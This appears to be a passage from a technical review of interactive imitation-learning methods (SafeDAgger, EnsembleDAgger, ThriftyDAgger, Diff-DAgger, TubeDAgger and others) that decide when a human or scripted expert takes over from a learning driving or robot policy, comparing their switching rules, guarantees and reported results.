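SafeDAgger's frame selection can also be improved. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bicer, Alizadeh et al., 2020) sorts unsafe frames into six groups by the car's direction (left, right or straight) and speed (fast or slow). In each round, the method concentrates queries on the two groups in which the learner is weakest. This method and SafeDAgger each made 3,200 queries to a scripted expert over ten rounds. On three unseen tracks, the average difference from the expert's actions was 13%, 34% and 10% lower with the new method than with SafeDAgger. The paper does not compare crashes on those tracks, so the safety benefit is unknown.

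The broadest comparison of selection rules uses CARLA, a simulator of town driving with pedestrians and traffic lights. Prakash, Behl and colleagues started from a learner trained on ten hours of a scripted expert's driving and tried five ways of choosing extra training frames in *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*. The table shows how many of 100 trips in dense traffic the resulting learners completed. The second column shows whether the rule needs new expert actions to choose the frames.

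| Frames chosen | New expert actions needed to choose? | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting learner) | – | 36 | 40 | 18 | 24 |
| Largest braking error | Yes | 50 | 57 | 33 | 26 |
| Largest error over all controls | Yes | 50 | 48 | 30 | 28 |
| Highest uncertainty of the learner | No | 39 | 36 | 23 | 27 |
| Expert's own frames with the largest error | No | 51 | 54 | 23 | 26 |
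| Junctions and turns | No | 55 | 51 | 33 | 23 |

Braking error worked well because most of the starting learner's failures came from not braking enough. SafeDAgger measures discrepancy only in steering, so it would have missed many of these failures. But measuring braking error on a new frame requires the expert's action, so this rule improves the training set but doesn't reduce the number of expert queries.

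The simple rule of keeping junctions and turns saves queries and did about as well in three of the four conditions. This matters for SafeDAgger because its first safety policy seemed to respond mainly to other cars and sharp curves, which a fixed rule could also detect. Differences of a few points mean little here, because when Prakash and colleagues retrained their starting learner with five seeds, its success rate in the new town and weather had a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

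### The curriculum conjecture

Zhang and Cho conjecture that SafeDAgger progresses faster because it performs an automatic form of *curriculum learning*, which means training on examples in a helpful order, usually from easy to hard. In each round, the safety policy selects frames that the current learner is likely to get wrong. Once the learner has mastered ordinary bends, for instance, those frames drop out and the tighter bends remain.

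There are simpler explanations. Difficult scenes are more common among the flagged frames, and extra practice on them would help in any order. The order also has a limited effect because each round's training set mixes the new frames with all the old ones. DAgger may also have wasted labels on situations that its early learners reached but a better driver never would, as happened with Mario.

One could test the conjecture by shuffling all the frames that SafeDAgger collects and training a new learner on them in a single round. If it drove as well as the original, the order would not have mattered. Haridas and colleagues did something similar with their disagreement rule. They started without any recordings and collected 746 frames over 50 rounds. A new learner trained once on those frames could drive the track, although the 1,139 ordinary recordings used in other runs were not enough. In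 that task, a learner could get the benefit of the finished dataset without receiving the frames in sequence. It is unknown whether the same holds for SafeDAgger in TORCS, but there is no strong reason to prefer the curriculum explanation.

### How selection changes the training data

Training only on flagged frames skews how often the learner sees each kind of scene. Suppose a drive has 90,000 frames of straight road and 10,000 frames of bends, and the safety policy flags 2% of the straight frames and 60% of the bends. SafeDAgger keeps 1,800 straight frames and 6,000 bends, so bends make up 77% of the new data instead of 10%. A random sample of the same size would contain about 780 bends.

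The old data reduces this effect. If the main dataset already held 50,000 frames, with bends making up the usual 10%, their share would rise only to 19% after this round. It would keep rising in later rounds if the safety policy continued to flag mostly bends.

Training on more frames from bends can make a network steer worse on straight roads when images are hard to tell apart or the network is too small. A network that could fit every image would avoid this problem, because the safety policy chooses frames based only on the image, so the right steering angle for a given image stays the same.

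Selecting data by the expert's action carries a further risk. For example, the expert might brake in ten of 100 nearly identical images because of a pedestrian the camera can't see. A rule that keeps only the learner's braking errors would keep those ten images and drop the other 90, which would teach the learner to brake every time it saw such an image.

The CARLA results don't quite fit this reasoning, since the braking rule did well and a rule that used only the learner's own uncertainty produced the over-cautious driver. In *Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning*, Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020) found that the uncertainty rule selected many frames in which the expert braked, but gave a very uneven mix of situations. The resulting learner braked so often that it ran out of time on many trips.

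Adding selected frames to the dataset can also make the learner drive worse in conditions other than those in which it collected them. Prakash and colleagues let learners drive alone in four kinds of weather and added the frames with large braking errors to the dataset. Between the second and third rounds, the success rate in those conditions rose from 50% to 57%, but in new weather it fell from 47% to 27%. When they instead kept the dataset at ten hours by deleting a random frame of the original recordings for each frame added, the success rate in new weather rose from 47% to 54%.

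Prakash and colleagues attribute the improvement to better control over the proportions of expert data and selected data. But deleting only the original recordings makes the selected share larger than it would be if the dataset kept growing. The remedy therefore can't work by diluting the selected frames, and the reason for its success is unclear. SafeDAgger doesn't limit the size of its dataset. Its learner transferred to three new tracks in TORCS, which is some evidence that it can handle new road layouts but doesn't show whether it can handle new weather.

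Flagged frames may also be less varied than a random sample, because they come in unbroken runs while the reference policy drives until the safety policy outputs "safe" again. If a typical takeover lasted two seconds, 30,000 labels would come from 500 takeovers, with 60 very similar frames in each. DAgger randomly sampled about one frame in 13 from more than three and a half hours of driving, yet SafeDAgger's learner improved faster. A designer might get most of the benefit by labelling only a few frames from each takeover. This would save little effort if a person handled the takeovers, because they would have to drive through each one anyway.

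### Does DAgger's guarantee carry over?

Zhang and Cho write that SafeDAgger "inherits much of the theoretical guarantees" from DAgger if τ gradually increases. They argue that once τ exceeds every discrepancy, the safety policy marks every state as safe, so the learner always drives, as in DAgger when β is zero.

This correctly describes which policy drives, but not what data the learner trains on. Steering angles run from −1 to 1, so the squared difference between two of them can't exceed 4. If τ is 5, no frame can count as unsafe. The learner drives the whole way, perhaps into a wall, and step 6 of the loop discards every frame. The next learner trains on the same dataset as the last one, so more rounds bring no improvement. DAgger would label every frame from the same drive, including those just before the wall.

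DAgger's proof depends on the labels. Ross and colleagues define the loss in each round as the learner's average error over *all* the states that the policy in control visits. Their bound on the learner's total cost holds because DAgger chooses each new learner to do well on the sum of these losses. SafeDAgger, by contrast, trains only on the flagged states.

A working safety policy does limit the damage. Let f be the share of frames that it flags, and let E be the learner's average squared error on those frames. If the safety policy is never wrong, the error on every other frame is at most τ, so the average over the whole drive is at most

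f × E + (1 − f) × τ

With f = 0.08, E = 0.02 and τ = 0.0025, the limit is 0.0016 + 0.0023 = 0.0039, which is quite tight. If the threshold τ rises to 4, nothing is flagged and the limit becomes 4, which every learner satisfies. Raising the threshold therefore weakens the assurance.

The proof also requires the training states to resemble those the learner reaches without help. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues show that the two distributions of states differ by at most 2Tβ, where T is the number of steps in an episode and β is the probability that the expert acts at any given step. The largest possible difference is 2, so the bound is useful only if β is below 1/T. For an episode of 1,000 steps, about 33 seconds of driving in TORCS, β must be below 0.1%.

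SafeDAgger's reference policy drove between 7% and 11% of the time at the start. Its takeovers come in runs instead of at random, so the relevant measure is how many drives contain a takeover. At those rates, most drives probably contained at least one.

The guarantee therefore applies only if takeovers eventually stop, and it matters why they stop. If they stop because τ was raised, the learner may still make large errors, and the loop no longer collects the labels that could correct them. If they stop with τ fixed because the learner has come to agree with the expert, the learner is close to the expert on the states it visits, provided the safety policy has not missed any errors. Zhang and Cho saw takeovers become rarer with a fixed τ and concluded that they did not need to raise it. This result is more encouraging than the argument about guarantees, although it is evidence from one simulator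 and not a proof.

Prakash and colleagues also argue that selection could give a better guarantee than DAgger's. In dense traffic, one wrong action can end a trip, which makes DAgger's bound grow with the square of the episode's length. They argue that the bound grows only linearly if the learner is accurate in such critical states, and that adding more of these states to the dataset produces such a learner. The first claim is sound, but extra examples make accuracy more likely without ensuring it. In addition, SafeDAgger's threshold is based on how far the two steering angles differ, which is a poor indicator of how serious a mistake would be.

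A designer who wanted to keep DAgger's training loss could also label a small random sample of the unflagged frames. In a drive of 390,000 frames with 30,000 flagged, labelling one in 50 of the rest would take another 7,200 queries. If each of those frames counted 50 times in training, the loss would on average equal the loss from labelling the whole drive. The sample would also reveal some of the missed alarms. A program could easily answer the extra queries, but a person would have to label the frames from video, probably less accurately than the frames from takeovers.

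## Switching on disagreement with the expert or on unfamiliar states

SafeDAgger's safety policy predicts the discrepancy between the learner's action and the expert's, but the danger of a discrepancy depends on where it happens. Suppose a drone flies at 2 metres per second and the learner's heading is 10 degrees off the expert's. After one second, the drone is about 35 centimetres to the side of the expert's path. This is harmless in an open field, but the drone would hit a wall 30 centimetres to that side of the path. A threshold strict enough to prevent the crash would also take control from the learner throughout the field, and loosening it to avoid that would let the drone crash.

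Menda and colleagues make this objection in *EnsembleDAgger* and conclude that the tolerated error should depend on the state. *ThriftyDAgger* applies the same argument to robot arms, whose grippers can stray from the expert's path while crossing empty space but not while closing on an object.

EnsembleDAgger uses how unfamiliar the current state is, which the learner can compute for itself, as a substitute for distance from hazards. A system that knew its distance from every hazard could calculate how much error to allow, but a learner with only camera images and an expert's recordings cannot measure that distance.

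### Doubt as a second signal

In EnsembleDAgger, the learner is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same task. All of them fit the expert's actions in the training states, so they agree there. Far from the training data, nothing forces them to agree, and their outputs spread out. The learner's action ā(s) is the average of these outputs, and their variance σ²(s) is what Menda and colleagues call *doubt*. The learner acts only if both conditions hold:

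‖ā(s) − a′(s)‖² ≤ τ  and  σ²(s) ≤ χ

As before, a′(s) is the expert's action and τ is the limit on discrepancy. The new threshold χ is the limit on doubt.

Suppose the expert steers at 0.10 on two different bends. On a familiar bend, five networks output 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, averaging 0.10 with a variance of 0.00004. On an unfamiliar bend, they output −0.20, 0.00, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The average is again 0.10, but the variance is 0.04, a thousand times larger. The discrepancy is zero on both bends, so a rule based on discrepancy alone would let the learner drive on both, even though its average matches the expert's steering on the unfamiliar bend only by luck.

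Computing discrepancy requires the expert's action, while computing doubt does not. Menda and colleagues point out that a program could check doubt first and query the expert only if doubt is low. But when doubt is high, the expert takes over and has to supply an action anyway, so the full rule needs the expert at every step. Menda and colleagues say that they were not trying to reduce queries.

Setting τ to infinity removes the discrepancy test. The system then needs the expert only during takeovers, so doubt is usable even when the expert is a busy person. ThriftyDAgger can similarly start a takeover when ensemble variance is high, and it compares the human's actions with the robot's only while the human is in control.

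### Why unfamiliar states might be dangerous

Menda and colleagues assume that experts keep clear of danger. If a pilot never flies close to walls, the recordings contain few states near walls, so a state unlike those recorded is more likely to be near one. High doubt is then a rough sign that danger is close, so the tolerated discrepancy should shrink as doubt grows. The team tried making the limit on discrepancy inversely proportional to doubt, but settled on two fixed thresholds because these are easier to interpret.

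The assumption can fail in both directions. A red road surface may be unfamiliar to a car trained on grey asphalt, though it is just as safe to drive on. An expert who must pass close to danger to do the job will provide many recordings there, so the learner's uncertainty will be low even though mistakes there are dangerous. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. They also assume that the expert mostly favours one action in each state, since an expert who sometimes passes a tree on the left and sometimes on the right could make the networks disagree even on familiar ground.

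### The pendulum and the running robot

The pendulum experiment tested whether the learner's doubt identifies the right states. Two numbers, the pendulum's angle and speed, fully describe its state, so Menda and colleagues could map where each rule let the learner act. The learner was an ensemble of ten networks. The motor had limited strength, and from some states even the expert could not bring the pendulum to its balance point.

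In each round, they chose χ and τ so that the doubt rule and the discrepancy rule let the learner act in equally large regions of the map. These regions grew from round to round. The doubt rule's region surrounded the labelled states. The discrepancy rule's region was scattered, and parts of it lay in dangerous areas where the learner's output matched the expert's by chance.

Under the doubt rule, the learner controlled the pendulum until it reached the edge of the familiar states, where the expert took over and labeled the states beyond. The resulting learner could balance the pendulum from a much larger range of starting states than the learner trained under the discrepancy rule, and none of the runs shown entered dangerous states.

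Most tasks have too many dimensions to map, so a designer usually could not adjust the thresholds to cover a chosen area. A second test therefore fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated six rounds of training 30 times. A run counted as a failure if the pendulum reached a state from which the expert could not recover. The doubt rule had no failures in 180 runs. The discrepancy rule had failures at both thresholds tested. The stricter threshold reduced them but made the learner worse.

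The discrepancy rule let the learner act in a region many times larger than the doubt rule did, so some of the difference in safety may come from how strict the chosen thresholds were. A stricter threshold is unlikely to explain why the doubt rule also produced the better learner, since stricter rules usually make the data more like plain demonstrations.

The second domain was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 18 sensor readings and six joint commands, scored by how far it runs. The learner had five networks. Training lasted seven rounds, each adding one run of up to 100 steps, and Menda and colleagues sampled each threshold setting 100 times. They measured how well the learner performed alone and together with the expert during data collection. Changing a threshold raises one score and lowers the other, so testing several thresholds gives a curve for each rule.

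For the same loss in joint performance, the doubt rule produced a better learner. Combining doubt with discrepancy always improved joint performance, as expected of a stricter rule. But the combination improved the learner over doubt alone at only one of the five pairs of thresholds, and only slightly.

HalfCheetah has no crashes, so its results are better evidence about data collection than about danger. The evidence that switching policies based on doubt protects the system comes mainly from the pendulum, where the expert moves towards the balance point and away from states it can't recover from, as the method assumes an expert will.

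### Other measures of novelty

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed to train and run the learner. The earlier *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) used a single network with *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of units. Running the same image through the network many times, with different units off each time, gives a set of possible actions. The learner acts if a large enough share of these actions lies within a distance τ of the expert's action. If the required share is 60%, for example, seven close actions out of ten would be enough.

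This rule combines discrepancy and doubt in one number, so it needs the expert's action at every step. On HalfCheetah, it was the only rule tested that let the learner act without lowering the joint score below the expert's. In a second simulation, where a car had to find its way out of a room using very noisy distance readings, the exact discrepancy rule was as safe as this one, but its learner improved less.

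Menda and colleagues later switched from dropout to ensembles based on a small test. They fitted several models to eight points on a wavy curve and compared the models' uncertainty with that of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The ensembles matched the Gaussian process more closely than dropout did, and the simplest ensemble needed 300 passes through the data instead of 2,400.

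A method can also measure novelty directly from the training data, without using the learner's outputs. Laskey (2018), in *On and Off-Policy Deep Imitation Learning for Robotics*, describes SHIV, which uses a *one-class support vector machine* to draw a boundary around most of the training states and treats any state outside it as risky. SHIV also treats states as risky if they are close to training states where the learner still gets the expert's action wrong.

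SHIV decides only which states the expert labels, and the learner stays in control, so it is not a safety policy in SafeDAgger's sense. Laskey wanted to keep the expert from influencing which states the learner reached, and to avoid needing an expert on call. MMD-IL (2013) had already used novelty to decide when to hand over control. SHIV performed about as well as DAgger with 71% fewer labels in a driving simulator and 64% fewer in a simulated task of grasping an object among clutter.

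Laskey's tests also give a reason to be wary of ensembles. When the learner first drove by itself on 50 driving tracks, a method based on disagreement among three classifiers passed more risky states as safe than SHIV did. The classifiers were linear and chose among only three steering commands, so they could probably all give the same wrong answer in a state far from their training data. EnsembleDAgger's networks are more flexible and output continuous actions, which should make them less prone to this, but agreement still doesn't prove that a state is familiar.

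It is difficult to decide how far a boundary around the data should extend. In the driving simulator, the planning program that served as the expert crashed 5.4 times per lap. With a moderate boundary, SHIV requested 1,524 labels and its learner crashed 6.1 times per lap. A very tight boundary increased the number of labels to 4,122 and reduced crashes only to 5.8. A very loose one reduced the number of labels to 521, but crashes rose to 13.2.

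### Familiar but delicate states

Novelty alone can miss states that are familiar but risky. In the task of threading a ring over a peg, for example, every successful demonstration includes the ring hovering above the peg, so the learner has seen many such states and its networks may output similar actions. Yet a slight tilt can wedge the ring against the side. ThriftyDAgger therefore also estimates the probability that the robot will fail, and calls the human if either novelty or this estimate is high.

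After training, the full method's learner completed the task unaided in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 for a version that used novelty alone. The lack of a failure estimate may not explain the whole gap, because the novelty-only learner also had less expert data. In successful training episodes, the human supplied an average of 8 actions under novelty alone and 44 under the full method. But more data was not enough by itself, since a version that used only the failure estimate collected 35 human actions per episode and also succeeded in 49 attempts.

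Novelty did better as a trigger for help after training. With a human available to take over, the novelty-only version succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, the version with only the failure estimate in 12, and the full method in all 20. The samples are small and each version had trained a different learner, but the results suggest that novelty can detect many of the situations where the learner needs help, even in a task with delicate steps.

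### When the expert has several good options

Many newer robot learners can represent more than one good way to do a task, which makes ensemble variance a less reliable sign of an unfamiliar state. In *Diff-DAgger*'s simplest example, a point has to travel around a circle to reach a goal, and the demonstrations go both clockwise and anticlockwise. At the start, some networks in an ensemble may choose one direction and the rest the other, so the variance is high even though the state is familiar and both directions work.

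Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, avoid comparing networks. Their learner is a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise in steps until a sequence of actions remains. To train it, the algorithm adds noise to the expert's actions and penalises the network for errors in predicting how to remove it. The size of these errors is the *denoising loss*. While the robot works, Diff-DAgger calculates the loss again for the actions that the policy has just proposed:

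1. The policy proposes a sequence of actions for the current observation.
2. The program adds many random samples of noise to this sequence and averages the network's errors.
3. It compares the average with the losses on the training data.
4. If the loss exceeds a high quantile of the training losses, usually the 99th percentile, for a set number of steps in a row, the expert takes over and finishes the task.

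The loss should be low when the proposed actions resemble those the expert took in similar scenes. A clockwise path and an anticlockwise path can therefore both have a low loss. The method also needs only one network and doesn't use the expert's action to decide whether to switch.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the signal predicts failure by training robot-arm policies until they succeeded about half the time, then running each for 100 episodes without help. The table compares the denoising loss with the variance of five diffusion policies.

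| Task | Failures flagged, denoising loss | Successes flagged, denoising loss | Failures flagged, ensemble | Successes flagged, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 23% | 81% | 69% |
| Pushing, one expert | 83% | 8% | 100% | 89% |
| Pushing, two experts | 100% | 48% | 29% | 10% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 18% | 22% | 73% |

One expert preferred to turn the pushed object clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When trained on both experts' demonstrations, the ensemble missed 71% of the failures, although one would expect it to raise more false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest that the conflicting demonstrations raised the variance on the training data. Since the program sets its threshold from that variance, the threshold rose too, and the variance on unfamiliar states no longer exceeded it.

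In the plugging task, the ensemble flagged successes more often than failures. The expert there was a randomised path planner, which can produce different routes from the same starting point. This variation may have made the ensemble's flags unreliable in a similar way.

The comparison probably favours the denoising loss somewhat, because every method used the same quantile and number of consecutive steps for a given task, and a different setting might have suited the ensemble better. The denoising loss also flagged almost half the successful runs in the two-expert task. Even so, its interventions gave more useful training data. With equal numbers of expert demonstrations, the final image-based plugging policy succeeded in 84% of episodes, compared with 49% for behaviour cloning and 37% for the ensemble method.

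*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from a single loss to the whole process by which a policy refines its actions. The policy learns a score, called an energy, and refines a random first proposal by adjusting it to raise the score. The training objective determines how much the score should rise during refinement. If the actual rise departs from this pattern at several planning steps in a row, the expert takes over.

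### How well novelty finds failures

In the broadest test of such scores, they were useful but far from reliable. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine scores, most of them measures of novelty or uncertainty, on simulated and real robot arms. They rated each by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, for which guessing gives 50%. With the best score chosen for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A designer who had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse. The comparison left out ensembles because of the computation they require.

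Most scores did worse under harmless changes when their thresholds came from runs in familiar conditions. In one task, the robot had learned to clean up a spill with white and grey towels, and the test used a green one. In another, the robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula. Some scores flagged nearly every run in these tasks, including the successful ones, though Xu and colleagues note that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Setting the thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions is one remedy, but it requires collecting those runs first.

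*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a method that raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. The second condition is meant to prevent alarms when unfamiliar observations are harmless. To detect unfamiliar observations, FIPER trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate only on observations like those in its training data, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar observation.

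For the actions, FIPER uses *entropy* instead of variance. Entropy measures how widely the policy's proposals are scattered over different options. Suppose half of a policy's proposals steer at −0.5 and half at 0.5, to pass a tree on either side. Their variance is 0.25. If the proposals are instead spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, many of them lead into the tree, but their variance is only about 0.08. Entropy is correctly higher for the even spread. With the steering range divided into ten bins, it is ln 10, or about 2.3, compared with ln 2, or about 0.7, for the two clear options.

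Across five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the methods Römer and colleagues compared it with. FIPER raises an alarm only if both of its signals are high, whereas EnsembleDAgger calls the expert if either of its signals is high. Requiring both reduces false alarms but can miss more failures. In the ring-and-peg task, for example, the view just above the peg may be so familiar that FIPER would raise no alarm, however uncertain the robot's actions are.

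*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) still tests for novelty first, then uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text, to discard anomalies that don't threaten the task. False alarms remain a problem for detectors that rely on the learner's own uncertainty. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) found that on real robots, both ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often triggered requests for help during runs that were going well, particularly in the early rounds of training.

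## Switching on a prediction of failure

The unfamiliarity of a state does not reliably predict whether the learner will fail from it, so some safety policies estimate how the task will turn out. ThriftyDAgger learns the probability that the learner will finish the task. TubeDAgger checks whether the robot is roughly where the expert would be at that moment, and Reward-DAgger tracks how much of the task the robot has completed.

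### The chance of reaching the goal

*ThriftyDAgger* needs a test for success, such as a check that the ring is around the peg. Let g(s) be 1 if state s passes the test and 0 otherwise. The method trains a Q function, which here gives the discounted chance of reaching the goal if the robot takes action a in state s and the learner stays in control afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[g(s₀) + γ g(s₁) + γ² g(s₂) + …]

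The present state is s₀, the states that follow are s₁, s₂ and so on, and E is the average over possible futures. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later success counts slightly less. Since an episode ends at the goal, at most one term is above zero, and Q stays between 0 and 1. The risk of an action is 1 − Q(s, a).

The experiments used γ = 0.9999. If the learner is certain to reach the goal in 175 steps, the longest episode allowed in the ring task, Q is 0.9999¹⁷⁵, or 0.983, and the risk is 0.017. Risk is therefore very nearly the probability of failure. Q is a true value function, which Zhang and Cho's classifier only loosely resembled, and it measures success at the task instead of agreement with the expert.

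Training uses stored steps, each with a state s, an action a and the next state s′. For each step, the algorithm calculates a target y and adjusts the network to shrink the loss ½(Q(s, a) − y)²:

y = 1 if s is a goal state, and otherwise y = γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the learner would take next. Suppose the network outputs 0.60 for lowering the ring from just above the peg, and 0.90 for the next state, where the ring is halfway down. The target is 0.9999 × 0.90, or about 0.90, and the loss is ½ × 0.30² = 0.045. Over many updates, high values spread backwards from the goal to the states that lead to it.

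Because the target uses the learner's next action, a step that the human drove can still train the network to predict what would happen with the learner in charge. In the ring task, the learner also ran ten test episodes alone after every 2,000 training steps, and the algorithm retrained the Q function on the results. Goal states are rare, so the algorithm included them in 10% of the examples in each training batch. The robot has to be free to fail in the test episodes, a drawback that the count of human actions leaves out.

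The training equation has no explicit signal for failure. If the ring is stuck against the peg, the next state is almost the same as the current one, and the target is 0.9999 times the network's own estimate. The only consistent value for such a state is 0, but each update lowers the estimate very little. A designer could set the target to 0 when an episode runs out of time. The function still learned something about failure, because the states it marked as risky included a ring wedged against the side of the peg.

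A network's output is unreliable far from its training data. For example, it might predict a 90% chance of success when a ring has rolled off the table. ThriftyDAgger therefore relies on the estimate only in familiar states, and calls the human in novel states regardless of the estimated risk. It returns control to the robot only when the estimated risk is low and the learner's action is close to the human's, which the paper treats as a sign that the robot is back in a familiar state. The estimate can be fairly rough because it is used only to separate risky states from the rest, not to choose actions.

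On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger's, 48 for LazyDAgger's and 24 for SafeDAgger's, but those three had fewer human actions to train on. A surgical robot then had to route a cable around four pegs using only camera images. ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference small enough to be only weak evidence that ThriftyDAgger is better. Behaviour cloning, trained only on the initial demonstrations, never succeeded.

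The version without a novelty test failed in 8 of 20 attempts even with a human available, which shows the limits of the risk estimate. The paper's averages imply that the estimate triggered help four times during the 12 successes and eight times during the failures. At least some attempts therefore failed despite help, perhaps because it came too late or ended too early.

### A tube around the expert's path

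*TubeDAgger* (2025) uses a region that a program computes once, before the learner's training starts. The program, GoTube, builds it as follows:

1. It takes a small ball of possible starting states and samples points on its surface, 512 at a time.
2. It runs the expert from the centre of the ball and from each sampled point.
3. At each time step t, it fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the states that these runs have reached. The ellipsoid has a centre cₜ, a radius rₜ and a matrix Aₜ that undoes the stretching.
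4. It adds more runs until the ellipsoid meets the required confidence level.

The series of ellipsoids forms a tube through time. During the learner's training, the safety policy calculates how far the current state s is from the centre of the tube:

q = ‖Aₜ(s − cₜ)‖ / rₜ

The value is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge. The expert takes over when q rises above an upper threshold and hands back control when q falls below a lower one.

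For example, suppose that at some moment the tube extends 0.5 metres from its centre along a path and 0.2 metres across it, and the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.7. A robot that is 0.3 metres ahead of the centre and 0.12 metres to the side has q = √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85, so the learner keeps control. If the robot moves to 0.15 metres to the side, q rises to 0.96 and the expert takes over. The expert then drives until q is below 0.7.

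Neither decision uses the expert's action or the learner's network. The tube stays the same as the learner changes, so no classifier needs retraining, and the learner may act differently from the expert as long as it stays inside the tube. The test checks only whether the expert would be in this state at this time, so it measures novelty more than it forecasts failure, and it predicts failure to the extent that leaving the expert's path leads to failure.

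The method suits experts that are programs, because a person could hardly perform a task 512 times from precisely chosen starting states. In the experiments, computing a tube took between ten minutes and three hours.

#### What the probability covers

At a given time step, let m* be the greatest distance from the centre that the expert can reach from anywhere in the starting ball. Let m̄ be the greatest distance among the sampled runs, and μ a factor slightly above 1 that adds a margin. Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *GoTube*, prove that with enough samples

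Pr(μm̄ ≥ m*) ≥ 1 − γ

Here γ is the permitted probability of error, not a discount factor. With probability at least 1 − γ, the enlarged radius covers everything the expert might do at that step. *TubeDAgger* prints the inequality reversed, which would mean that the tube is probably too small. It also gives μ as 1.1 in the main text and 1.0 in the appendix, although the theorem requires a value above 1.

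TubeDAgger sets γ to 0.2 in its experiments, which gives 80% confidence at each step. The theorem does not give a confidence level for a whole episode. If the chance of an error is 20% at every step, the chance of at least one error could, in the worst case, reach 100% after five steps.

The theorem also assumes that the system is deterministic and changes smoothly. Gruenbacher and colleagues describe GoTube as not yet suitable for systems with random disturbances. Two of TubeDAgger's four main test tasks involve running robots, whose feet change speed almost instantly when they hit the ground, so the smoothness assumption is doubtful for those two tasks.

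Most importantly, the statement is about the expert, not safety. A learner inside the tube may still be about to leave it, and being outside isn't always dangerous. An ellipsoid can also include places that the expert avoids, such as the wall on the inside of a bend. *TubeDAgger* suggests checking the tube against known hazards and recording more expert runs if they overlap.

The paper also proposes checking the finished learner by computing a second tube around the learner's runs and testing whether it lies inside the expert's tube at every step. The paper concludes that if it does, and the learner stays in its own tube for the whole episode with probability p, then the learner is as safe as the expert with probability p. This requires a probability for the whole episode, which GoTube's step-by-step theorem does not provide. The conclusion also fails if the expert's tube contains a hazard.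 The paper reports no results from this check.

#### The clock

The safety policy needs the time elapsed in the episode, because it compares the robot's state with the ellipsoid for that moment. Suppose a delivery robot waits ten seconds for a pedestrian. It is still on the right path, but the ellipsoid for the current time is now further along, so q rises until the expert takes over. If the expert cannot make up the lost time, q never falls far enough to return control to the learned policy. *TubeDAgger* names this as a limitation and suggests estimating the robot's place in the sequence from its state. For now, the method suits tasks that start in similar states and proceed at a regular pace.

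The width of the tube also affects how often the expert takes over. If the tube is very narrow, the expert drives nearly all the time and the method becomes behaviour cloning. The expert rarely takes over when the tube is very wide, and the learner stops improving too early.

#### Rewards and switches

The main experiments used two running tasks, ant and HalfCheetah, and two balancing tasks, single and double pendulum. The table gives the median reward of the trained learner over five runs, using the best thresholds found for each method.

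| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8,013 | 8,066 | 7,740 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,197 | 10,790 | 9,135 |
| Double pendulum | 8,651 | 8,666 | 9,360 |
| Single pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

TubeDAgger's reward was 15% lower than EnsembleDAgger's on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on the double pendulum, though the paper describes the rewards as the same across methods.

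The paper also counts context switches up to the point where the learner could solve the task alone. The main text and the appendix give different counts:

| Task | Source | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Main text | 242 | 219.8 | 186.5 |
| Ant | Appendix | 171.5 | 235 | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | Main text | 536.2 | 109.2 | 84 |
| HalfCheetah | Appendix | 316 | 66 | 30.5 |
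| Double pendulum | Main text | 2,327.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Double pendulum | Appendix | 118 | 188 | 0 |
| Single pendulum | Main text | 1,426.4 | 283.6 | 31.6 |
| Single pendulum | Appendix | 94 | 155 | 0 |

The main text calls its figures means, but the appendix's figure for the ant task is too far from the main text's to be a median of the same runs. A mean and a median never differ by more than one standard deviation, which the main text gives as 35 for TubeDAgger on this task. *TubeDAgger* does not explain the discrepancy, and the sentence that reports the result refers readers to the appendix's figures. The appendix also lists between 0 and 3.5 expert actions for each method and task, which is impossible alongside dozens of switches because every takeover includes at least one expert action.

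TubeDAgger has the lowest or joint lowest count on every task in both sets of counts, so it probably switches less often, but how much less is unknown. On the ant task, the reduction relative to EnsembleDAgger is 15% by one count and 96% by the other. Neither count includes the expert runs needed to build the tube.

### Progress scored by a general model

Reward-DAgger (Li et al., October 2026) works with any policy because its safety policy uses only the camera images and the written instruction. A vision-language model called Robometer estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

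In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained this model on more than a million recordings covering 21 kinds of robot. The progress label for each frame of an expert's recording is the fraction of the recording that has passed, so frame 30 of 120 gets 0.25. This label is crude, because a robot that spends the first half of a recording reaching for a cup gets 0.5 before touching it.

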